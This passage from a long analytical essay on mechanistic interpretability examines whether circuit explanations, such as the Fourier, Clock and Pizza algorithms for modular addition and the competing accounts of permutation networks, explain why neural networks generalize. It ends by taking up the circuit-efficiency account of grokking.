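Saying that the network gets unseen pairs right because it contains a generalizing circuit is circular, since "generalizing" partly means getting unseen inputs right. The Fourier account avoids this circularity by describing the computation as waves in the weights and activations, which one can look for without knowing whether any answer is correct. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn against a related mistake, the redescription fallacy. An enormous formula for the whole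 network would be true but useless as an explanation of what the network does in a particular case. They expect a mechanistic explanation to identify parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organization that produces the behavior. The Fourier account includes all three, from the embedding that supplies the waves to the output weights that score the answers.

The algorithm is therefore a constitutive explanation of the network's correct answers. It also meets the interventionist standard, because removing the key frequencies destroys performance and removing everything else does not. In the four runs with other random seeds, removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, compared with 4.73 for guessing.

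The argument also depends on the learned weights. The trigonometric identity holds for every pair of angles, but it helps with the number 7 only if the embedding puts 7 at the correct angle. In a random 30% of the table, each number appears in about 67 pairs, so the network has many examples from which to learn its angle. If the training set had contained no pair with 7 in it, nothing would have moved 7 to its position on the circle, and the network would probably fail on any sum involving 7. The algorithm therefore explains success only on new combinations of numbers that appeared in training.

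### What it takes for a network to run an algorithm

All this assumes that the network runs the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define precisely what that means, treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. Intervening on a model means overriding some of these rules, in the simplest case by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and leaving the rest unchanged.

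Let $L$ be the low-level system, here the network, and $H$ the high-level algorithm. A translation $\tau$ turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map $\omega$ matches each intervention $i$ on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. The two models correspond if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that the map covers. In other words, one gets the same result by intervening on the network and translating the outcome as by intervening on the algorithm directly.

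For example, suppose the network adds 20 and 30, and a researcher records the activations that encode where the sum lies on each circle. The researcher then runs the network on 60 and 50 and overwrites the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the network uses those activations as the algorithm's "position of the sum", it should now answer 50 instead of 110. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. It is a harder test than deleting activations, because the algorithm predicts a particular new answer and not just worse performance.

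Whether we find an algorithm in a network can depend on how much freedom we allow the translation. In one of their examples, a network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find groups of neurons that matched the intermediate comparisons in a trained network, but they found a match after rotating the coordinates used to describe a layer's activations. The translation is also linear for the modular-addition network, where the waves in $a+b$ are weighted sums over many neurons.

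Saying that a network runs an algorithm means almost nothing if there is no limit on the translation. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if arbitrarily complicated translations are allowed. A huge network that stores all 12,769 answers would then count as running the Fourier algorithm, if it met the theorem's conditions.

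Geiger and colleagues accept this and keep the permissive definition. They deny only that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more anyone could want when the aim is to explain one fixed behavior of one system at one time. But people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not examined. Then it matters how the system encodes the algorithm, because new inputs have to feed into the same computation, which is unlikely unless the encoding is "native to how the system works".

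The Fourier account does well here because Nanda and colleagues read the ten patterns off the network's own output weights, without having to search through elaborate translations until one worked. The network's last step therefore uses these patterns.

The match is still not perfect. Geiger and colleagues point out that when a network departs from an algorithm on some input, it strictly implements a messier algorithm that includes the departure, although the simpler one may explain more. The modular addition network behaves like a slightly noisy copy of its algorithm, since its test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when Nanda and colleagues replaced its logits with the fitted cosines. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post in which he first presented the work, Nanda says that even this model has some details that "we didn't fully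 understand". Such details matter to explaining why the answers are right only if they are large enough to change which answer gets the highest logit.

### Weights that nobody trained

One can also write down a working set of weights by hand. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with a single layer of neurons, no attention, and squaring in place of ReLU. Each neuron gets a frequency $k$ and three phases. Its input weights are $\cos(w_k a+\varphi_1)$ for the first number and $\cos(w_k b+\varphi_2)$ for the second, and its output weight for the answer $c$ is $\cos(w_k c+\varphi_3)$. Gromov chose $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ at random for each neuron and set

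$$\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$$

As in He and colleagues' account, this choice removes the phases from the wave in $a+b-c$, which adds up across neurons, while every other wave keeps its phase and roughly cancels. With $N$ neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies, what remains is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \tfrac{N}{2}\,[c=a+b]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $P$ and 0 otherwise. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) contains essentially the same derivation. Random phases cancel only approximately, unlike the evenly spaced ones in Pearce and colleagues' proof, so a narrow network of this kind makes mistakes. Its accuracy rises with its width until it gets every pair right.

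Trained networks come close to these weights. Gromov found that the combination $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered tightly around zero after training with either plain gradient descent or AdamW. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the handwritten ones, since training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar agreement for a network that adds four numbers modulo 11.

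The handwritten weights can also explain failures. For the task $(a+b)^2$ modulo a prime, Gromov adapted the output weights so that each answer $c$ responds to a number whose square is $c$. Most squares have two roots, but the output weights for each answer can match only one. When $a+b$ is the other root, the network has no peak at the right answer. It should therefore be right about half the time, and its accuracy is about 51%.

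The handwritten network has no training set, so no pair is more "unseen" than another. Yet the explanation of why it gets 60 + 50 right is the same as for a trained network, so that explanation includes nothing about training data or learning. Similarly, nobody would say that a pocket calculator generalizes because it gets sums right that nobody has typed into it before.

The Fourier circuit explains something about generalization as well as arithmetic, because its algorithm shows why the trained weights produce correct answers on unseen pairs. These pairs are no harder than the training pairs because the network does the same thing with both. Explaining a correct answer therefore doesn't require knowing whether the pair was in the training set, as it would for a lookup table that covered only that set.

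Training data affects whether a network ends up like this. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs, while those trained on 60% or more generalized straight away. But the data affects the answers only through the weights. Relabeling every training pair as a test pair after training would not change the network's answers. Philosophers of science say in such cases that the weights screen off the training data, meaning that the data makes no further difference once the weights are fixed. The data is therefore needed to explain why training produced those weights, but not to explain what the finished network does.

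### What ablation shows about the gap

The finished network is close to 100% accurate on both training and test pairs, so its generalization gap is close to zero. When the key frequencies are removed, performance collapses on both sets. Nanda and colleagues measure excluded loss, the loss after this removal, on the training pairs, and it is high by the end of training. The gap should therefore still be small after the ablation.

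Ablating parts of the finished addition network shows that its accuracy depends on the circuit, but it doesn't show that the size of the gap between training and test accuracy does. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment changed the labels and found that the gap changed while training accuracy didn't, a result that ablating the finished addition network can't produce.

A network partway through training is more informative because its training and test performance still differ widely. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, performance improved, which suggests that the remaining memorization was interfering with a circuit that already worked.

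They define restricted loss as the loss after keeping only these waves, but the definition doesn't specify which pairs to use. They describe the result of a similar ablation on the finished networks from other seeds as test performance. The choice of pairs hardly matters, because after this ablation the logits depend only on the sum $a+b$, so the network gives the same answer to every pair with that sum, whether or not the pair was in the training set. The ablation therefore closes the gap between performance on training pairs and unseen pairs by construction, and the only open question is whether that performance is high or low.

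A harder problem is that the ablation can make a lookup table appear to add correctly on pairs it never saw. The ablation finds the waves by applying a Fourier transform to the logits for all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs. Keeping only waves in $a+b$ amounts to averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum and then discarding most of the frequencies. Consider a lookup table that is right on its training pairs and gives random answers elsewhere. Exactly 113 pairs add up to 50 modulo 113. About 34 of them are in the training set, and the table answers 50 for all of those, while its answers for the other 79 are scattered over the whole range. The averaged logits clearly favor 50, so the ablated table gives the right answer even on pairs it originally got wrong. Keeping five frequencies instead of all 56 weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

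A rise in accuracy after this ablation is therefore weak evidence of a generalizing circuit. A low loss is better evidence, because averaging and filtering also shrink the logits. For the imaginary lookup table, the right answer's lead over its closest rival after the ablation would be about one-eightieth of the lead that the table gives its stored answers. If the original lead was 20, the new one would be about 0.25, and the loss would still be above 4, not far from the 4.73 of guessing. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that restricted loss stayed high during memorization. When it later falls far below that level, averaging over memorized answers is no longer a plausible explanation, and the network must contain strong waves in $a+b$.

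Sager and colleagues fitted cosines on the training pairs, and the fitted cosines got every held-out pair right. This check has a similar weakness, because the method has the addition rule built into it. A sum of cosines of $a+b-c$ adds correctly whenever its coefficients are positive. Fitting the cosines to a lookup table would also give positive coefficients, since the table's logits also peak at the right answer on the training pairs.

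Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiment with fresh output weights avoids both problems, because they fitted those weights on the training pairs alone and assumed no waves. If the layer of neurons had only memorized the training pairs, the new weights would not have gotten unseen pairs right so long before the network itself did. Their result supports the same conclusion as Nanda and colleagues' and is the cleaner evidence about the gap.

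### The charge that circuits only describe

Some researchers think that studying finished networks is the wrong way to explain them. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) is named for methods that look at a network's final state and ignore how it developed. As an analogy, she describes how Europeans believed for centuries that other birds fed cuckoo chicks out of hospitality. Without knowing how the cuckoo's behavior evolved, people had difficulty seeing that the cuckoo was tricking its host.

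She worries that researchers tell similar just-so stories about networks when they find a pattern that makes sense to them and assume the network relies on it. The pattern might instead have been useful only early in training, making it a vestige like the human tailbone, or it might be a side effect that was never useful. She recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints from earlier in training to see whether the story still holds.

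Ablation offers some protection against this, but not enough in her view. Her follow-up essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, discusses language models that learn to fill in missing words, in which some attention heads specialize in a single grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Removing these heads from a finished model does more damage than removing others, which suggests that the model needs them for grammar. But the model might have stopped relying on them long ago, and removing them could still do damage because other parts had already become entangled with them.

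Across 25 models trained from different seeds, Saphra and her co-authors found no significant correlation between how strongly this structure appeared and how well the model handled grammar. They found convincing evidence that the structure mattered only when they intervened during training. Suppressing it left the model persistently poor at grammar, and promoting it made grammatical ability appear earlier. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives a contrasting example. Some image classifiers have neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but preventing them from forming during training improves performance.

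Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to most of mechanistic interpretability in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper co-written by Saphra. They call this work "fundamentally descriptive" and argue that it identifies the computations a model performs but neglects why those computations developed and how to make a model develop them. They want a science of training that lets researchers predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

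Part of this criticism is that an explanation of a finished network may be wrong. The Fourier account is less open to this complaint than most because Nanda and colleagues also ran the ablation in reverse, removing everything except the key frequencies, and the network did slightly better than when it was intact. Removing a vestige could cause damage if it had become entangled with the rest of the network, but a vestige could not do the whole task by itself, as the key frequencies can. The same network may contain a real vestige, since its embedding has a sixth frequency that later layers hardly use, although nobody has traced where that frequency came from.

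As Saphra recommends, Nanda and colleagues also followed the circuit through training, in five runs, and tried changing the training itself. In the run they show without weight decay, the network never generalized and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the Fourier circuit never formed. Removing weight decay is a fairly blunt intervention because it affects every weight in the network. The result also doesn't show that the circuit always requires weight decay, since Gromov's smaller networks learned their waves without it.

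The other complaint is that the Fourier algorithm, even if correct, doesn't explain why the network came to be this way. That is true, but it is an objection only if the question is why training produced this network. Saphra herself grants that not all claims require looking at training, and points out that people knew eyes see and hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about evolution. She has fairly modest claims in mind, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property. The Fourier account is much more ambitious, but it too is a claim about what the parts do now.

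"Descriptive" is also a misleading word for the Fourier account. Millière and Buckner use the term for models that restate a phenomenon without showing what produces it, and the Fourier account does show what produces the right answers. Biderman and colleagues seem to partly agree, since they call identifying mechanisms "precisely the causal, explanatory work that distinguishes science from description". Their objection is that most circuit research leaves out the training history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include both Saphra and Biderman, lists studying how models learn and trying to understand their mechanisms completely as separate research orientations. That distinction seems more accurate than calling one science and the other description.

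The criticism is stronger when it concerns scope. Biderman and colleagues note that we usually don't know whether a circuit found in one language model also exists in a larger version, in a model trained from another seed, or at an earlier point in training. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces. In Woodward's terms, the Fourier explanation is invariant across all the inputs to one network, but this doesn't show that it holds for other networks.

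Modular addition is an unusually favorable case because researchers have checked many networks. Even so, an explanation of one network applies to others only if it leaves out some detail. One network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and others use different sets, but most use only a handful. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about language models, where the neurons in a circuit can change during training while the overall mechanism stays the same. They conclude that a scientific theory has to describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't change from case to case.

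Even after finding the right level, we can't predict which networks will have the mechanism. Someone who knew the Fourier algorithm perfectly could explain every answer of the network trained on 30% of the pairs, but couldn't work out from the algorithm alone that a network trained on 20% would still be failing after 40,000 epochs.

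## What follows if different circuits generalize equally well?

An explanation of how networks add can leave out which frequencies each network uses, because the method is the same whichever frequencies it uses. But some networks seem to use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two ways of getting from circular embeddings to the right answer. They call one the Clock, which is the method Nanda and colleagues described, and the new one the Pizza. Networks of both kinds can get every unseen pair right, so it is unclear how much the difference matters for explaining generalization.

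### Clock and Pizza

Both methods place the numbers on circles. The Clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the point halfway between 12 and 4, but closer to the center. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on this clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the center. Each sum has its own line, and the regions closest to that line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

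The midpoint's direction is half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite to that. To get the sum, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. They are also easy for ReLU neurons, since a pair of neurons with opposite inputs adds up to an absolute value. At frequency $k$, the Pizza's score for the answer $c$ is approximately

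$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza's score also depends on the first factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, so the Pizza distinguishes sums poorly when the midpoint is near the center. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the center even though the sums differ. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

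Zhong and colleagues use two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in the embedding of $b$. The Pizza adds the two embeddings, so it should respond to both in the same way. The Clock multiplies them, so its response to a change in one depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

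| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Learned | Constant |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Changing the attention rate moves networks from one method to the other. The transformer uses its learned attention weights at a rate of 1, constant attention at 0, and a mix of the two in between. Networks with a low rate mostly used the Pizza and those with a high rate mostly used the Clock. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved to higher rates as the networks got wider. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that learned attention can perform multiplication, so a network without much of it has to rely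 on its other layers.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description neatly. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their test for circular embeddings, and at most 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left them for future work.

### Two readings of the same permutation networks

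Clock and Pizza networks differ in architecture. In work on permutations, two groups of researchers trained networks under the same conditions but reached different conclusions about what the networks do.

The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that results from performing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer. It scores each answer by adding up the diagonal of the final matrix. The right answer produces the identity matrix, which has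 the largest total. Modular addition can be represented by rotation matrices, whose entries are cosines and sines, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

Their evidence resembles the evidence for the Fourier algorithm. In their main network, the predicted scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the product matrix in the more important representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing. Replacing the neurons' activity with the entries of the product matrices lowered the loss by 70%.

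Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They found neurons that test whether the answer belongs to a particular set of permutations, called a coset, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

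A neuron can test whether the answer is in this set by adding two values, one for each permutation. The first value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place the permutation that acts first moves object 1 to. The second depends on which place the other permutation sends to place 5. The values cancel if the two places are the same, so a neuron that fires is evidence that the answer is outside the set. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

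Stander and colleagues checked this in 128 networks. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%. They also tested predictions specific to their account. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should prevent the values from canceling, while reversing both signs should do no harm. Accuracy fell to zero in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make the neurons' tests cleaner, because a neuron would then fire whenever the values failed to cancel. This change reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

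The earlier ablations seemed to support a different algorithm because an ablation removes whatever lies in certain directions, regardless of how the network computed it. Neurons that respond to cosets also concentrate on a few representations under the Fourier transform for permutations, so removing those directions would ruin a coset circuit as well as a matrix-multiplying one. Stander and colleagues explain the match with the logits similarly. A candidate answer scores higher when it shares more cosets with the right answer, and the number of shared cosets correlates with the score that the representation account predicts.

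Their own interventions had a similar weakness. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They conclude that both earlier groups had noticed real properties of individual neurons without working out how the neurons combine. In their account, each neuron uses a representation that shuffles a small set of vectors. A neuron input is of this kind if and only if it has both of the properties that the earlier groups found.

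Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Their method builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then finds the inputs on which the real network's logits are guaranteed to be close enough to the idealized ones that the correct answer still has the highest logit. A good explanation should make this quicker than running the network on every input. They trained 100 networks, which got essentially every input right. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy for any of them, although they acknowledge that a more generous translation of it into a proof might have done better.

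Their proof failed for some networks, and many of these visibly departed from their explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. So one detailed explanation covered only about half of the successful networks, even though they all had the same architecture, task and training procedure.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the methods for modular addition are versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5 is 11. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder,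 and only 11 is in both cosets.

A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a neuron can still narrow down the answer. A neuron with one frequency is active for numbers near each other on that frequency's circle, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies are active for different sets, and the right answer is in all of them. This is another way of describing how several frequencies separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

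They also prove how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, six frequencies give a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of its own score. If the modulus were ten times as large, eight would be enough. The number of frequencies in their trained Clock, Pizza and plain networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

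The other evidence comes from fitting waves to neurons in networks with one to four layers. Replacing the first layer's neurons with single-frequency waves did not reduce accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller factors, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency instead of a small number. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this. They conjecture that the algorithm extends to groups in general.

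In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the Clock occurs naturally. They downloaded trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues and looked at the inputs to the neurons for one frequency. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. If the Clock's attention layer had already added the angles, the inputs should have formed a ring. Hundreds of newly trained networks with constant or learned attention gave nearly identical results.

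This is good evidence that the neurons in both kinds of network receive similar inputs. But it doesn't explain the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs, where the right answer's logit depended heavily on $a-b$ in one network and hardly at all in the other.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their proposal to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Their algorithm requires neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer, but it does not specify how the neurons do that. The Clock and the Pizza are supposed to differ in how they do it, so someone could accept all of these findings and still say that there are two algorithms.

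### How many explanations pass the tests

So far the disagreements have been between a few explanations that researchers happened to think of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

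They searched in two ways. In the first, they listed the possible sub-networks, checked which could compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 25 distinct interpretations that matched the neurons' activations exactly.

In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is true but not both. The other checks whether only the first or only the second is true. They looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, and tested each match with Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions. In 159 cases, the network responded to every swap as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had such matches, each in several places.

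These matches link logic gates to small groups of neurons, so they don't rely on the arbitrarily complicated translations in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. But XOR is an extreme case. It has only four input combinations and few intermediate steps, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The Fourier algorithm has to match 113 logits for each of more than 12,000 input pairs, and it would be surprising if as many rival explanations passed. Still, a perfect score on the field's tests does not show that an explanation is the only one.

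Méloux and colleagues consider accepting this and asking only that an explanation be useful for predicting or controlling the network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) instead suggest further criteria, using the permutation dispute as their motivating example. Other things being equal, they prefer explanations that are simple and unify many observations. They see promise in the proof method of Wu and colleagues, whose paper Jaburi co-wrote, because it favors explanations with several of these qualities.

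In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an explanation without first identifying that explanation. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behavior, then compare internal activations. The resulting score is close to 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, and 0 if its own variants are always the better match.

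To check the test, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and turned each into 100 transformers. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same program scored high when compared with one another. The average score was 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

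They also applied the test to language models that had to complete sentences with the right person's name. Earlier work had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and the Pythia models another. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. They did not test modular addition, but the intermediate scores for the sorting programs suggest that whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm may not have a yes-or-no answer either.

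### What the successful networks share

Suppose the Clock and the Pizza really are different methods. One network uses the Clock, another uses the Pizza, and both get every unseen pair right. Which method a network uses therefore makes no difference to whether its answers are right. On the interventionist view, an explanation should cite what would change the outcome, so an explanation of why both networks generalize has to cite something they have in common.

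For these two methods, it is possible to say what that is. Write the logit for $c$ as

$$\sum_k \beta_k(a,b)\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the weights $\beta_k$ may depend on the inputs but not on $c$. If no weight is negative and at least one is positive, the right answer wins for every pair whenever the modulus is prime, by the same argument as for the Fourier algorithm. In the Clock, the weights are constant. In the Pizza, they are $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, which is never exactly zero if the modulus is odd. In the squaring networks of He and colleagues, they are the square of that cosine. Changing the weights from one of these forms to another leaves the answers right, while making them all negative would turn the right answer into the lowest-scoring one. What matters for correctness is that the weights are positive, and it doesn't matter how the network produces them.

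The difference still matters for other things. At modulus 59, the Pizza's weight at a single frequency can be as low as 0.027, which leaves almost no margin. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the failures concentrated at particular values of $a-b$. Accuracy in the Clock network didn't depend on $a-b$. An explanation of that pattern of mistakes has to mention the Pizza.

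The plots that Zhong and colleagues use to locate the boundary include only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. These plots show that networks can generalize perfectly with either method, but they can't rule out that the attention rate affects how often networks do so or how much data they need.

A property that networks share can be too general to explain why they generalize. All successful networks compute $a+b$, but that only restates what needs explaining. The formula with positive weights is more informative, because the logits of a lookup table do not have that form. Some other proposed properties are too narrow. Wu and colleagues found that in the networks they could explain, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it relates to the right answer. That is true of the Clock but not of the Pizza, where the score also depends on $a-b$.

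Even the formula may not cover every network that adds correctly. Zhong and colleagues found networks without circular embeddings that also reached 100% accuracy, and their logits may not follow it. Following the formula is enough to get every pair right, but it may not be necessary. If it isn't, the formula would explain why Clock and Pizza networks generalize, but not why every network that generalizes on modular addition does so.

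### Does each network still have its own explanation?

A mechanist could reply that none of this affects the explanation of any particular network. A diesel engine can get a car up a hill without spark plugs, but an account of how a gasoline engine works still has to include them. Similarly, a constitutive explanation of a Pizza network has to mention midpoints and absolute values, even if another network succeeds without them.

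This is right about the trained-network question. A network's answers are produced by the parts it uses, even if another network uses different parts. Removing the spark plugs stops the gasoline engine, even though diesel engines run without them. So the argument from shared features doesn't show that circuit explanations of single networks are false or unnecessary.

The reply assumes that each network has one true explanation of its own, and the evidence for that is weaker. Ablations supported two different explanations of the same permutation networks, and dozens of explanations of the XOR network passed every test. Some of these explanations may be compatible. Wu and colleagues treat the representations and the cosets as two aspects of the same neurons, so both research teams could have described what they saw correctly but still been wrong about the network as a whole. Others are harder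 to reconcile, such as the two XOR algorithms, which assign different intermediate steps to the same network. If several incompatible explanations pass, either the tests are too weak or there is no fact about which algorithm the network runs at that level of detail.

That uncertainty matters less for an explanation based on shared features. Researchers who disagree about whether attention multiplies or the neurons take absolute values can still agree that the logits are sums of waves in $a+b-c$ with positive weights, because they can check this directly from the logits.

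The mechanist's reply also doesn't help with the general question. Explaining a hundred networks separately would show how each gets its answers, but it would support conclusions about another network only if the explanations had something in common. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where similar networks learn the same circuits, from weak universality, where they share only the underlying principles. They found that networks differing only in their random seeds used different representations, and different numbers of them, and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how others behave.

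## Why would training replace a memorizing circuit with a generalizing one?

A network that has memorized its training pairs already gets them all right, and training never uses the other pairs, so it isn't obvious why more training would change its method. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that a generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one because it produces the same answers on the training pairs with smaller weights. They derived four predictions from this idea and tested them. Three of the predictions concern two kinds of behavior that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported before.

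### What training can still improve

With weight decay, training tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{(x,y)}\log\frac{e^{o_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{o_{y'}(x)}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the number of training examples, $o_y(x)$ is the logit for answer $y$ on input $x$, and $\|\theta\|$ is the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights. The first term is the loss used in earlier sections, which is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. The second is weight decay, with strength $\alpha$.

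The cross-entropy term stays above zero even at perfect accuracy. If the right answer's logit is 10 above each of 112 wrong ones, the term is about 0.005. With a lead of 20, it is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Varma and colleagues prove that if training accuracy is perfect, multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 always lowers this term. But larger logits normally need larger weights, which raise the weight penalty, so training settles where the two effects balance.

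A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logit it produces for a given parameter norm. Suppose a network adds the logits of a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing circuit. Training can then keep the same logits on the training pairs with a smaller norm by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. This lowers the loss even though training accuracy can't rise any further. The two circuits disagree on unseen pairs, so test accuracy rises when the generalizing circuit's logits become larger than the memorizing circuit's.

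### Three ingredients and a simulation

Training produces grokking only under three conditions. A generalizing circuit that fits the training data must exist, it must be more efficient than the memorizing circuit, and it must develop more slowly. Without the last condition, the network would never go through a period of memorization.

Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating the competition without a neural network. They used two fixed lookup tables, one of which gives a logit of 1 to the right answer for every input. The other does the same for training inputs but assigns that logit to a wrong answer for every test input. The simulation multiplies the tables by strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$ and adds the results. Gradient descent adjusts only those strengths.

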